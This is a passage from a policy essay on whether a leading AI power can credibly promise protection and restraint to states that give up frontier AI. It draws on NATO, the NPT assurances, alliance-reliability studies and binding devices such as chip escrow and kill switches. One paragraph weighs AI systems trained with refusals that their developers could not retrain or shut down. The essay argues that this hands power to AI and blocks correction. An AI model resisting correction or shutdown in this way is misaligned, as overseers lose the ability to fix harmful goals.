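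Sunk costs are easier to imitate. The guarantor has already spent the money, so it cannot affect the later decision. The spending would be informative only if an aggressive state were unwilling to match it, and Patell and Guest show that such a state would pay more than a restrained one. Suppose exploiting the lead is worth 100 to the aggressive state and nothing to the restrained one, and a preventive war would cost either of them 20. The restrained state will pay up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive state will pay up to 120, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to gain 100. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one.

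The same logic applies when the guarantor wants another state to give up frontier AI. A guarantor that plans to exploit that state gains at least as much from its giving up frontier AI as an honest guarantor does, so it will pay at least as much to bring that about. Generous aid or cheap access to AI models may be worth having, but it is poor evidence that the guarantor will show restraint later.

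Installment costs have the same weakness. In Quek's example, a state builds a nuclear base in a foreign country to show that it will defend that country. Construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. An aggressive guarantor would keep paying for upkeep because the expense is small compared with the opportunity it is waiting for. But if a sincere guarantor stopped paying, the recipient would at least have a warning that the guarantor's intentions might have changed.

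Reducible costs are more promising. In Quek's example, a government signals its willingness to fight by building bomb shelters, and recovers part of the expense through lower losses if war comes. Patell and Guest reverse the idea by having the guarantor hand over something valuable that it gets back only if it keeps its promise. An aggressive state can make this deposit too, but would lose it by breaking its word. In the illustration, a deposit worth at least 100 would restrain such a state without pressure from angry voters or foreign governments.

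In Quek's experiments, all four signals improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did when costs were low. This is mildly encouraging, but the experiments tested whether signals are believable, and a believable promise can still fail if the guarantor later becomes overwhelmingly strong.

### Uncertainty about the lead

The illustration assumes that the guarantor will gain its lead, which is uncertain. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would want to trample anyone. The adversary may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint has to last only until then. They consider restraint much more feasible under these conditions. The United States would have to reassure the adversary only enough to keep it from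 concluding that war is worth the risk.

A recipient can reason similarly. Suppose it sees a 20 percent chance that its guarantor will ever gain a lead large enough to change the payoffs from 10 against 15 to 100 against 15, and a 25 percent chance that the government of the day would exploit such a lead. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percent. If better laws and institutions cut the chance of exploitation from 25 to 10 percent, the overall risk would fall to 2 percent.

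Modest measures can therefore help even if none would stop the most determined government. Patell and Guest suggest several that the United States could take soon. It could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, give Congress more say over the use of force, and tighten the rules for reporting covert action. Legislation is useful against type shift because it can outlast the president who signs it, but it has to anticipate new kinds of weapons. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress, which never became law, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. A strike by AI-enabled weapons might not involve members of the armed forces or last that long.

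Uncertainty lowers the recipient's estimate of the risk, but it does not strengthen the promise. If the lead arrives, the guarantor still stands to gain 100 and lose 15, as in the illustration. An adversary still has its weapons and its AI program, so it can reconsider its position as the evidence comes in. A recipient that has given up its own AI program will find that harder.

### Devices for binding the guarantor

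Fearon mentions that a rising state may have an interest in giving away some sources of its new strength, because other states then have less reason to attack it. This is a possible way out of the commitment problem, and several proposals apply it to AI. Some would make something the guarantor values vulnerable to other parties. Others would remove the guarantor's ability to break its promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. They consider the most drastic devices speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

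One proposal is to hold AI chips in escrow, meaning that a third party would keep them as security for a promise. The United States could house the chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Chips can stay abroad indefinitely, so the United States would not have to get them back, as it would with a simple cash deposit. A patient guarantor could wait for a cash deposit to be returned and then break its promise.

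The main difficulty is making the deposit large enough. The chips that the United States would be willing to place abroad today might be worth little to it after years of AI-driven growth, and chips lose value as better ones appear. A guarantor strong enough to overpower the recipient might also take the chips back by force. But it would at least have to act against the recipient and the host country at once, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the attack.

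In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler discussed "active shields", weapons that can only respond to an attack. A guarantor whose arsenal consisted mostly of such weapons could defend itself and its friends but could not strike first. However, the weapons must detect whether an attack is under way. Their owner has a motive to fake an attack to trigger them, and an enemy has a motive to conceal a real one.

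A geofence, which disables a weapon inside a given area, avoids most of this difficulty because the weapon only has to detect its own location. But a geofence around a recipient's territory, which the recipient might find appealing, would also prevent the guarantor from using the weapon there to defend the recipient, so the negative assurance would undercut the positive one.

A guarantor could also train its AI systems to refuse orders that violate another country's sovereignty. It would write this principle into the model specification, the document that describes how a developer intends its AI to behave. Current training methods do not reliably produce such refusals, and someone with access to the model's weights can easily remove them. Even a model that refused every hostile order could contribute to ordinary research that later yields weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction.

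The main difficulty would remain even if the training worked perfectly, because the guarantor could still change the system. According to Forethought, a refusal would bind the United States only if it could not retrain the AI, turn it off, replace it with a more powerful one, or destroy its data centers. This amounts to a permanent transfer of military and political power to AI, which Americans would have good reason to reject. It would also be very hard to verify, because other states would have to judge who would win a struggle between the AI and the people trying to regain control. Developers need to be able to correct AI systems whose goals turn out to be wrong, so a refusal that nobody can remove would make accidents harder to stop, and the recipient of the assurance could be among the victims.

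Hardware-enabled guarantees would build the limits into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a secure processor that can verify how the chip has been used and block uses that break agreed rules. The chip would accept new rules only if all participating states, or a large majority of them, approved them with cryptographic signatures. A new government could not rewrite the rules alone, which makes this one of the better answers to the type-shift problem. States could also receive the power to disable one another's chips. They would not expect to use it regularly, but it would give states that are behind in AI some leverage.

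The main difficulty here is that a state could secretly produce or stockpile chips without the secure processor, or tamper with chips that have one. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive testing of a random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one device from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 percent chance for a batch of 100. A single compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. A state that can make its own chips could also abandon the agreement by producing unrestricted ones, though this would happen gradually and give others time to react.

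Aarne and Petrie also observe that leading states would prefer such a system to guarantee other countries' sovereignty while preserving the leading states' advantage. Lagging states might do better to insist on preserving the balance of power, for example through limits on computing power or shared access to the best models. A guarantee of sovereignty restricts only the threats its drafters can foresee. If an unforeseen technology appears later, the lagging states may be too weak to demand new terms. An AI security assurance is closer to what the leading states would prefer.

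Kill switches on American data centers are the bluntest device. Forethought, which credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, imagines a deal in which allies supply the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI. If the United States withdrew that access, the allies could destroy its data centers. This is appealing because the penalty would grow with the American lead in AI, which those data centers produce. But the switches would have to keep working, and the United States would have a strong incentive to disable them quietly or build new data centers without them. A small state might also hesitate to use a switch, since destroying another country's data centers would be close to an act of war.

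An automatic trigger would spare the small state that decision, but a false alarm could then be disastrous. Patell and Guest point to a legal precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported that Iran was seriously violating the agreement, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member therefore could not use its veto to protect Iran, whereas Russia used its veto to protect itself when it broke the Budapest Memorandum. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the result, so enforcement still depended on each government's decision.

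### The problem of undisclosed systems

These devices restrain only the systems they cover. To be fully reassured, other states would have to believe that the AI systems they know about cannot or will not be used against them, and that no other powerful systems exist. Patell and Guest note that verifying the second claim might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States to rule out secret data centers. The United States would be reluctant to allow this, partly because inspectors could learn how to build more capable AI.

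American secrecy rules show how hard it would be for the United States to prove that it has no undisclosed AI systems. The Department of Defense protects its most sensitive technology through Special Access Programs. For some of these, the Secretary of Defense can limit reporting to a few senior members and staff of the congressional defense and intelligence committees. If most of Congress does not know about a program, a foreign government can hardly be confident that it doesn't exist. Patell and Guest suggest ending this reporting exception for weapons derived from AI. They admit that even announcing the change could alarm adversaries, because it would imply that such weapons were coming.

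Openness could prevent some commitment problems from arising. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarizes an argument by Debs and Monteiro that stronger states can deter investment in weapons that take years to build if they can see the investment, because they can threaten to strike before the weapons are ready. Better monitoring of data centers might therefore help a great power keep another from racing ahead. A small recipient could not make such a threat, so monitoring would help it mainly if a stronger state was willing to act on the warning, or if the recipient still had time to leave the agreement and resume its own AI program.

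### Why NATO rarely needed such devices

NATO's members worked far harder to make the United States' promise to fight credible than to restrain the United States. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) describes the central American problem after 1945 as how to credibly threaten war in defense of the country's global interests. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a state could make its commitments more believable by tying its own hands. American troops in Europe are a familiar example, because an attack that killed them would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. Their presence supported NATO's positive assurance. To restrain the United States, the allies relied mostly on the treaty's general promise not to use force and on American self-interest.

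The restraints the alliance engineered usually bound countries other than the United States. Before West Germany joined in 1955, it pledged not to produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and Western European governments set up an agency to check compliance. In the 1960s the United States began fitting locks to nuclear weapons it kept in Europe, partly to prevent allied forces from using the weapons without permission. Patell and Guest cite these locks to support the idea that states can credibly lock certain weapons, but the locks did not restrain the American president, who could authorize the weapons' release.

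The United States mostly restrained itself without such devices. In 1966 France demanded that foreign forces leave the country, and American troops were gone about a year later. The United States faced something like the first set of payoffs in the illustration, 10 against 15. Staying by force would have gained it little and damaged an alliance it needed against the Soviet Union. The Greenland dispute shows that an American government can still be tempted to coerce an ally, but that dispute arose when other countries could punish coercion.

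The alliance also began under favorable conditions. When the allies signed the treaty in April 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and much of Europe was still recovering from the war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, and the European economies soon grew strongly. The allies therefore relied on a guarantor whose relative power was about to decline, the opposite of Fearon's rising state.

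The nuclear monopoly is also a reason not to be too pessimistic about AI. For four years, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to subjugate its friends. But its arsenal was small, and ruling Western Europe by force would have been ruinously expensive. A decisive strategic advantage would make this much less expensive, so the precedent is more reassuring about a moderate AI lead than an overwhelming one.

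## A one-way promise to states that are not allies

The argument from NATO also assumes that the obligations are mutual, but under an AI assurance the guarantor would protect a state that owes it no help in return. The recipient would instead agree to stay out of frontier AI.

### What each side gives, gets and keeps

Besides helping one another in an emergency, NATO members must maintain and develop their capacity to resist armed attack through "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid", under Article 3 of the alliance's founding treaty. The phrase comes from the Vandenberg Resolution of June 1948, in which the US Senate described the kind of security arrangement it wanted the country to join. The senators wanted partners that would add to American security rather than depend on it.

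In 2016 the allies applied the same idea to cyberspace with the Cyber Defence Pledge. Their leaders accepted a national responsibility, in line with Article 3, to strengthen the cyber defenses of their own infrastructure and networks. Each government promised, among other things, to fund these defenses adequately, share information about threats and train its people. NATO assesses progress every year against agreed metrics. The leaders reasoned that interconnected allies are "only as strong as our weakest link". An intruder in one ally's systems may be able to reach another's, so each ally has a selfish interest in how well the others defend themselves.

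At The Hague in 2025, the allies agreed that by 2035 each would invest 5 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) every year, which would be $25 billion for a country with a GDP of $500 billion. At least 3.5 percent of GDP goes to core defense, and up to 1.5 percent can go to related needs such as protecting critical infrastructure and defending networks. NATO explicitly bases the commitment on Article 3, which covers self-help. In 2025 the European allies and Canada increased their core defense investments by more than $139 billion, according to NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026).

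President Trump treats such spending as part of what allies owe in return for American protection. Before the Ankara summit in July 2026, he criticized the allies, and Spain in particular, for spending too little on defense. He also complained that they had not supported his war in Iran, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026).

NATO thus asks the states it protects to build up their strength, while the guarantor in an AI assurance would ask the recipient to hold back in a technology that may become central to its defense. The recipient could still pay for soldiers and secure networks. But a guarantor that resents allies for doing too little might come to resent the recipient for being weak, even though the guarantor had asked it to hold back.

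| | NATO ally | Guarantor of an AI assurance | Recipient of an AI assurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives | Help to every other ally, and steady spending on its own defenses | A promise of help, restraint or both, perhaps with access to AI | Its own development of frontier AI |
| Gets | Help from every other ally | Fewer states building frontier AI | Protection, and perhaps access to AI |
| Keeps | Its forces, its networks and its own technology programs | All of its AI capabilities | Its other forces, and AI below the frontier |

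But mutual help may matter less than the premise suggests. Iceland has belonged to NATO since 1949 without an army. The 1960 treaty between the United States and Japan requires the United States to defend Japan but doesn't require Japan to defend American territory, and this largely one-way promise has lasted for more than sixty years. Iceland's location and Japan's bases are continuously useful to the United States, and either country could withdraw access. A one-way promise can therefore last if the guarantor keeps getting something it would miss. The recipient of an AI assurance supplies restraint, which is useful to the guarantor only as long as the recipient could otherwise build frontier AI.

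NATO contains a bargain that resembles an AI assurance. Twenty-nine of its 32 members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they rely mainly on American ones. This arrangement has held for decades and is probably the best evidence in favor of the AI proposals. But those members gave up only one kind of weapon, whereas frontier AI could strengthen almost every part of a state's military and economy. The 29 states are also treaty allies, which a state receiving an AI assurance does not have to be.

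### Nuclear promises to states outside an alliance

The closest precedent for promising security to non-allies comes from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, while five states that already have them may keep them for the time being. Some non-nuclear states wanted to know what would protect them once they signed, and the UN Security Council responded with *Resolution 255* (1968).

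The resolution states that if someone attacked a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons, or threatened to, the Security Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately under the UN Charter. It also "welcomes the intention" of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, stated in matching declarations, to provide or support immediate assistance to a victim that has joined the NPT. The resolution reaffirms the right of self-defense, which every UN member already had.

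This promise commits the nuclear powers to very little. It does not cover a conventional invasion. Welcoming an intention does not make it a duty, and the promised action must go through the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. Ukraine received much the same promise in the Budapest Memorandum, with the results already described.

The Council adopted the resolution by ten votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining. India's position shows why a state outside the Cold War alliances could find the promise weak. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. The government in Beijing pledged that year never to use nuclear weapons first, but it had not joined the declarations on helping victims. Once it took over China's seat on the Council in 1971, it could veto any action against itself. Non-aligned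 states also wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons against them, but Resolution 255 contains no such negative assurance. India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and both eventually built nuclear weapons. They had many reasons, but neither thought the Council's promise was a substitute for having its own weapons.

The nuclear powers offered more in 1995. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and its members were about to meet in New York to decide whether to extend it. On April 11, six days before the conference opened, the UN Security Council adopted *Security assurances* (1995), better known as Resolution 984. In it, the Council took note of statements by all five nuclear powers that included negative assurances.

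Resolution 984 also sets out what should happen after a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear member of the NPT. The nuclear-armed permanent members "will bring the matter immediately to the attention of the Council" and seek its help for the victim. The Council invites other states to answer a victim's request for technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian assistance, and intends to recommend procedures for compensation from the aggressor.

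The strongest commitment is still to raise the matter and ask the Council to act. China's declaration, reproduced in *Security Assurances*, likewise commits it only to "take action within the Council". But China promised never to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, while the other four nuclear powers made exceptions. China also called for a treaty to make such promises legally binding, as many non-aligned states had for years.

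No worldwide treaty of that kind followed. In May 1995 the NPT's members extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states lost their most obvious chance to demand better terms. Latin American states did better by acting as a region. They created a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and all five nuclear powers ratified a protocol promising not to use nuclear weapons against its members. States outside an alliance can therefore get a binding negative assurance, at least when the nuclear powers give up little by granting it.

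Resolution 984 also covers medical and technical help for victims. A state can send doctors or engineers without confronting the attacker, so a promise of such help is easier to believe than a promise to fight. An AI assurance could borrow this idea by including help restoring hospitals, payment systems and power supplies after a cyberattack. This promise would deter few attackers, but the guarantor would have less reason to break it.

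### How well security promises have worked

Research on nuclear weapons supports the idea that protection can persuade states to forgo a powerful technology. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees make recipients significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons.

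South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. The United States then pressed it to stop, partly by threatening their wider relationship, and the program stalled. This supports the finding that guarantees matter, but it also shows that American pressure helped stop the program. South Korea could test American reliability by starting a program and stopping it again, which would be hard for a recipient that had given up the people and computers it needs for frontier AI.

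*In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) examines three other exceptions, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which moved toward nuclear weapons to some degree despite having a bilateral American guarantee. Ladha still considers such guarantees remarkably useful overall. None of the three ended up with nuclear weapons, which suggests that a guarantee reduces a state's interest in its own weapons without removing it.

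In Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), a threatened state weighs the danger of abandonment, in which its protector stays away when war comes, against the danger of entrapment, in which the protector drags it into a war it would rather avoid. A firm commitment, such as foreign nuclear weapons on the state's soil, may reduce the fear of abandonment but increase the fear of entrapment. The state may therefore turn down the commitment it would find most convincing. A recipient that hosted its guarantor's AI systems or data centers might similarly worry about becoming a target in someone else's war.

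These studies deal with whether states believe a promise. The evidence on whether guarantors keep their promises is less reassuring. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) compared what allies did in wars between 1816 and 1944 with what their treaties required, and found that they kept their commitments about three-quarters of the time. Earlier research had found a rate of only about a quarter, partly because it measured whether allies fought alongside each other, even though many treaties did not require them to fight.

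*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the period to 2003 and used newer data. It found that allies kept their commitments about half the time overall, but the rate fell from about two-thirds before 1945 to less than a quarter afterwards.

These figures probably understate how reliable alliances are in general, because they include an alliance only if a war tests it. An attacker is more likely to start a war when it expects the victim's allies to stay out, so the figures leave out alliances that deter attacks because everyone believes in them. The figures are more informative about promises that an attacker has reason to doubt, and an AI assurance to a non-ally could well be such a promise.

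Hardly any of this evidence covers non-allies. The studies of reliability count formal alliances, and Bleek and Lorber focus on guarantees to allies. Guarantors also often choose allies whose fate they already care about, so some of the apparent effect of a treaty may come from the interests behind it. Resolutions 255 and 984 made the broadest security promise ever given to non-allies, but that promise has no record of success or failure because no state has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945.

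### An illustration of the recipient's choice

We can use invented numbers to show how reliable a promise must be before a state should give up frontier AI for it. Suppose that joining the arrangement brings the state aid, access to AI and other benefits worth 10 in total, and that it keeps them whatever happens later. If it then faces a serious threat and its guarantor fails to protect it, it would lose 100 if it had no frontier AI capability of its own. With that capability, it could defend itself better and would lose only 60.

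Let p be the chance that the state ends up facing a serious threat without help. To keep the sum simple, p is the same whether or not the state joins. If it joins, it can expect 10 − 100p. If it refuses and keeps its own program, it can expect −60p. Joining is better when

10 − 100p > −60p

which means that 40p has to be less than 10, so p has to be below 25 percent.

The calculation is different for an ally that keeps its forces. Suppose an alliance also brings it 10. If its allies failed to come, it would lose 60, the same as if it had never joined. Its expected result is 10 − 60p inside the alliance and −60p outside, so it gains 10 from joining however unreliable its allies are.

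| Chance of facing a threat without help | Joins and gives up frontier AI | Refuses and keeps its program | Joins an alliance and keeps its forces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 0 | −6 | 4 |
| 25 percent | −15 | −15 | −5 |
| 40 percent | −30 | −24 | −14 |

This largely explains why small states can accept NATO's vague promise. For a state that keeps its own defenses, an unreliable promise is still better than none. This calculation leaves out the risk of being drawn into another member's war, and it would be less favorable if the state neglected its forces because it expected others to save it. Article 3 is partly meant to prevent that neglect.

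The figures on alliances fit non-allies only loosely, but we can apply them to the example. There, p is the chance that a serious threat arises multiplied by the chance that the promise then fails. If promises fail a quarter of the time, as in the older study, a state certain to face a serious threat would be no better or worse off by joining. If they fail half the time, joining is worthwhile only if the state puts the chance of a serious threat below 50 percent. A safe country can therefore accept a fairly unreliable assurance that would be inadequate for a country in real danger.

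The guarantor could also make joining more attractive without making its promise any better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions economic sanctions as a way to bring in reluctant states when inducements such as security are not enough. If sanctions made refusing worse by 10, the advantage of joining would double from 10 to 20, and joining would be worthwhile up to a 50 percent chance of failure. The recipient would have good reason to sign but would be no safer than before. A government's acceptance of an assurance is therefore weak evidence that it trusts the guarantor.

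### Why bargaining power falls as the leader advances

The illustration treats the choice as a single decision, but the guarantor can reconsider every year whether the recipient's restraint is still worth the protection it promised. Suppose the guarantor would lose 100 if the recipient built frontier AI. If the recipient has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, its restraint is worth 10 to the guarantor. Some years later, the guarantor has pulled far ahead and the recipient's chance has fallen to 1 percent, so its restraint is worth only 1. If the guarantor has to spend 5 to protect the recipient, keeping the promise was worthwhile at first but no longer is.

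*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes this problem in a formal model of a technology race. A leader could pay a laggard to stay out, but once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer race effectively, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and rejects the deal. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

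Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its discoveries instead. The laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology and receives other technical knowledge in return. That knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to keep complying. In the model, such bargains can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

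When near-term AI advances bring only small benefits, a leader can persuade a laggard that is far behind not to compete. But if both those benefits and the stakes of winning the race are high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader into a deal. In some cases, the gap between them must be neither too small nor too large.

A promise of protection is more like the payments than the shared knowledge, because it does not keep the recipient close enough to the frontier to resume racing. An assurance that came with a steady supply of technical knowledge would be stronger. But a guarantor that wants fewer states near the frontier would be reluctant to share that knowledge, and it would not help a state that lacks the chips to use it.

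A right to leave the arrangement has the same weakness. Under Article 13 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an ally can leave one year after giving notice, and it keeps its forces. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a four-month notice period for an agreement that limits the computing power its members use to train AI. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so this period would give members time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Such a clause could be useful to a state that already has chips and engineers, but a recipient that had to start from nothing could leave in four months and still need years to build what it had given up.

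Finke also expects great powers to comply with such an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, and Finke is unsure they will. If that trade ended, a recipient would lose bargaining power, even if its guarantor had once been eager to make the deal.

However, bargaining power can come from things other than frontier AI. Forethought suggests that middle powers build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, because powerful AI needs them to create economic value. Most of them are outside the United States today. If they remain scarce, other countries could keep much of the wealth that AI creates and would have something to withhold. A state that makes essential chipmaking equipment could make its exports conditional on being protected, which would make the arrangement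 more mutual. Countries such as the Netherlands and Japan could do this, but few others have as much to withhold.

### Balance of power or sovereignty

A recipient's bargaining power is likely to be greatest at the start, so the terms it asks for then matter a great deal. Aarne and Petrie distinguish balance-of-power guarantees, which keep any one state from getting too far ahead in AI, from sovereignty guarantees, which let a state pull ahead as long as it does not use its AI to threaten other states' sovereignty.

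To preserve a balance of power, states could cap the size of AI models or the computing power used to train them, although better algorithms would still let capabilities grow under these caps. They could instead limit the total computing power in data centers, or give each bloc the ability to disable much of the others' AI computing power. They could also run all frontier development as a joint international project. Each option would require the leader to slow down, share control or accept some vulnerability.

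A sovereignty guarantee requires less of the leader. The leader might promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, such as very advanced missile defense. That promise would be useful mainly to nuclear powers and the states they protect. Other states would need a broader promise that the leader will not deploy powerful offensive weapons that threaten them. Under either promise, the leader can continue to develop AI and enjoy most of the benefits.

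That is why leading states would prefer it. Aarne and Petrie think lagging states may instead use their military and economic leverage to push for a balance-of-power guarantee while they still can, since they may be too weak to renegotiate once unforeseen weapons appear. A nuclear-armed lagging state would still have some leverage then, though less than before, and a small recipient without nuclear weapons would have even less.

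A sovereignty guarantee is meant to lower p, the chance that the state faces a serious threat without help. A balance-of-power guarantee can also reduce what the state loses if that happens. Suppose that, in the illustration, shared technology cuts the loss after a broken promise from 100 to 80. The gap between joining and refusing then narrows from 40 to 20, and joining is worthwhile up to a 50 percent chance of failure instead of 25 percent. Sanctions on states that refuse had the same effect on this threshold, but shared technology leaves the recipient better off if the promise fails.

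A balance-of-power guarantee that keeps the United States and China level with each other could still leave every other state far behind both. The most useful guarantee for a small state is probably shared access to leading models. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which a state runs a leading model on its own secure chips. The chips would prevent the state from copying the model or removing its safeguards, but the provider could not take the model back or see how the state uses it. The state would therefore keep the model even if the provider broke its promise. It would still depend on others for newer models, so the protection would fade unless the sharing continued.

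Such guarantees are burdensome for the leader, so it might be more likely to offer a security assurance. A recipient with enough bargaining power could ask both for a promise of protection against present threats and for shared models in case the leader later changes its mind.

### What the leader would be paying for

Critics of this reasoning can reply that most states would give up nothing by promising not to build frontier AI, because they could not build it anyway. These states lack the chips, electricity and engineers, and the cost of competing keeps rising. Davidson thinks catching up with the United States would be very hard even for wealthy democracies such as the United Kingdom and Japan.

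The objection is right for such states. A country that could never have frontier AI would lose 100 in a crisis whether or not it had joined. Joining would bring it 10 at no extra risk so, like the ally that keeps its forces, it should accept even an unreliable promise. The 25 percent threshold applies only to states that have, or could get, a capability worth keeping.

But the objection also removes the guarantor's reason to offer anything in return. If the recipient could not have built frontier AI, it would have held back without a promise. The guarantor will probably not do much to keep a promise if the recipient gave up nothing for it. The history of nuclear weapons is consistent with this. By 1995 more than 170 states had joined the NPT, although Stafford and Trager estimate that only about 40 states were capable of developing nuclear weapons. The general promise to all the treaty's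 non-nuclear members was weak. The United States gave stronger protection to states such as West Germany and Japan, which could have built the weapons and mattered to it for many other reasons.

A leader could still want states that cannot compete alone to refrain from pooling their resources in a joint program or hosting data centers for a rival. It might also want their diplomatic support or their help in stopping chip smuggling. The leader would need this cooperation continually, so it would have more reason to keep its promise than if it received only restraint it could take for granted. The parties should write these terms into the bargain so that the recipient knows what it can withhold.

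The leader might also worry more about dangerous capabilities than about competition. A fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach as algorithms improve, so a small state that can never catch up with the leader might still be able to build something dangerous a few years later. If the state promised restraint only on frontier AI, the promise would not cover this. The leader would need the state to stay below a fixed level of capability, which is a larger concession and deserves more in return.

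Restraint by other states is most valuable if the leader stops too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two powers would then have a strong and lasting reason to compensate others for staying out, since any state approaching the frontier would threaten the halt.

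A recipient is therefore more likely to stay protected if the leader has accepted limits on its own AI. Those limits would slow the growth of the gap between them, and the leader would still need the recipient's cooperation. If the leader keeps advancing while everyone else holds back, each year of progress makes the recipient more dependent on the promise and gives the leader less reason to keep it.

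## What a shared alliance identity adds

The fourth premise is that a shared identity supports the allies' obligations. But an AI assurance could go to a state that the guarantor's voters hardly think about. If NATO's promise depends on a shared identity, it is a poor precedent for an assurance to that state.

### How identity could make a promise believable

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues introduced the idea of a security community, whose members have "real assurance" that they will settle their disputes without fighting each other (quoted by EUISS, the European Union's security research institute). Some security communities merge under one government, but in those Deutsch called pluralistic, the members stay independent, as the North Atlantic countries have.

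A security community is closer to a negative assurance than to a positive one, because its members do not have to defend each other. Norway and Sweden had no reason to fear each other for most of the twentieth century, but Norway joined NATO in 1949 and Sweden only in 2024, so NATO did not commit them to each other's defense until then. Anyone who explains Article 5 by shared identity therefore has to show why that identity would lead members to defend each other as well as keep the peace among themselves.

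In a 1996 essay in *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, Risse argues that democracies settle disputes at home through law and compromise, and expect other governments with the same habits to behave similarly abroad. France and Britain therefore did not feel threatened by the United States in 1945, though it was far stronger than they were, while Soviet power alarmed them. Democracies bring these habits into their alliances. They consult before deciding, and they consider it improper to use their economic or military weight against one another. Over time, leaders start to include their allies when they think about what "we" need.

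Risse's best evidence is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers worried about the fate of West Berlin as much as about New York. They hesitated to trade away obsolete American missiles in Turkey because an open trade would look like selling out an ally. Kennedy gave the missiles up anyway, in a secret deal with Moscow. He may have kept the deal secret out of consideration for the Turks, but the secrecy also kept them from objecting.

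The Suez crisis of 1956 is harder for this account to explain. Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt, and the United States used economic pressure to make them stop. Risse explains that each side felt the other had betrayed the community, so the usual restraint broke down. That may be right, but a theory that covers both the consultation of 1962 and the coercion of 1956 is difficult to prove wrong. It also gives a small state little reassurance, since the restraint failed when the allies disagreed about something important.

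*Why is There No NATO in Asia* (Hemmer and Katzenstein, 2002) argues that shared identity helps explain why, after the Second World War, the United States joined a multilateral alliance in Europe but preferred to deal with its Asian partners one by one. The United States did help found the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) in 1954, but the treaty treated an attack on one member only as a danger to peace and safety, and the organization had no unified command. American officials saw Europeans as near equals who could be trusted with influence over a joint alliance, and Asians as alien and inferior. One State Department memo admitted that this "is indeed our attitude".

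Hemmer and Katzenstein draw the mechanism from social psychology. When people divide gains within their own group, they tend to care about the total, but with outsiders they care more about staying ahead. A strong state that identifies with weaker states will therefore accept arrangements that give those states some power over it. In an AI assurance, a guarantor that regards the recipients as outsiders will probably offer each a separate deal. Canada favored a North Atlantic pact in 1949 partly to avoid facing the United States alone.

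Hemmer and Katzenstein explain which promises the United States was willing to make. They do not investigate whether the form of an alliance affects its success, so their history does not show that the United States would have kept its word to Europe more faithfully than to Asia.

The founding of NATO also shows how quickly people can build a shared identity. Until March 1948, officials discussed a European or Western European alliance. By the end of that year they were talking about a North Atlantic community and insisting that it was centuries old. A coalition formed around AI could try something similar. But NATO's founders had a common religious heritage, democratic institutions and a recent war to work with, and recipients chosen because they might build frontier AI could have much less in common.

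### Whether shared interests explain it better

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and interest, think that shared threats hold alliances together. In Stephen Walt's version, states align against the power that seems most dangerous, given its strength, proximity, offensive weapons and apparent aims. On this view, talk of a common civilization in 1949 mostly helped to sell the North Atlantic Treaty to Congress. Hemmer and Katzenstein accept that some of that talk served this purpose.

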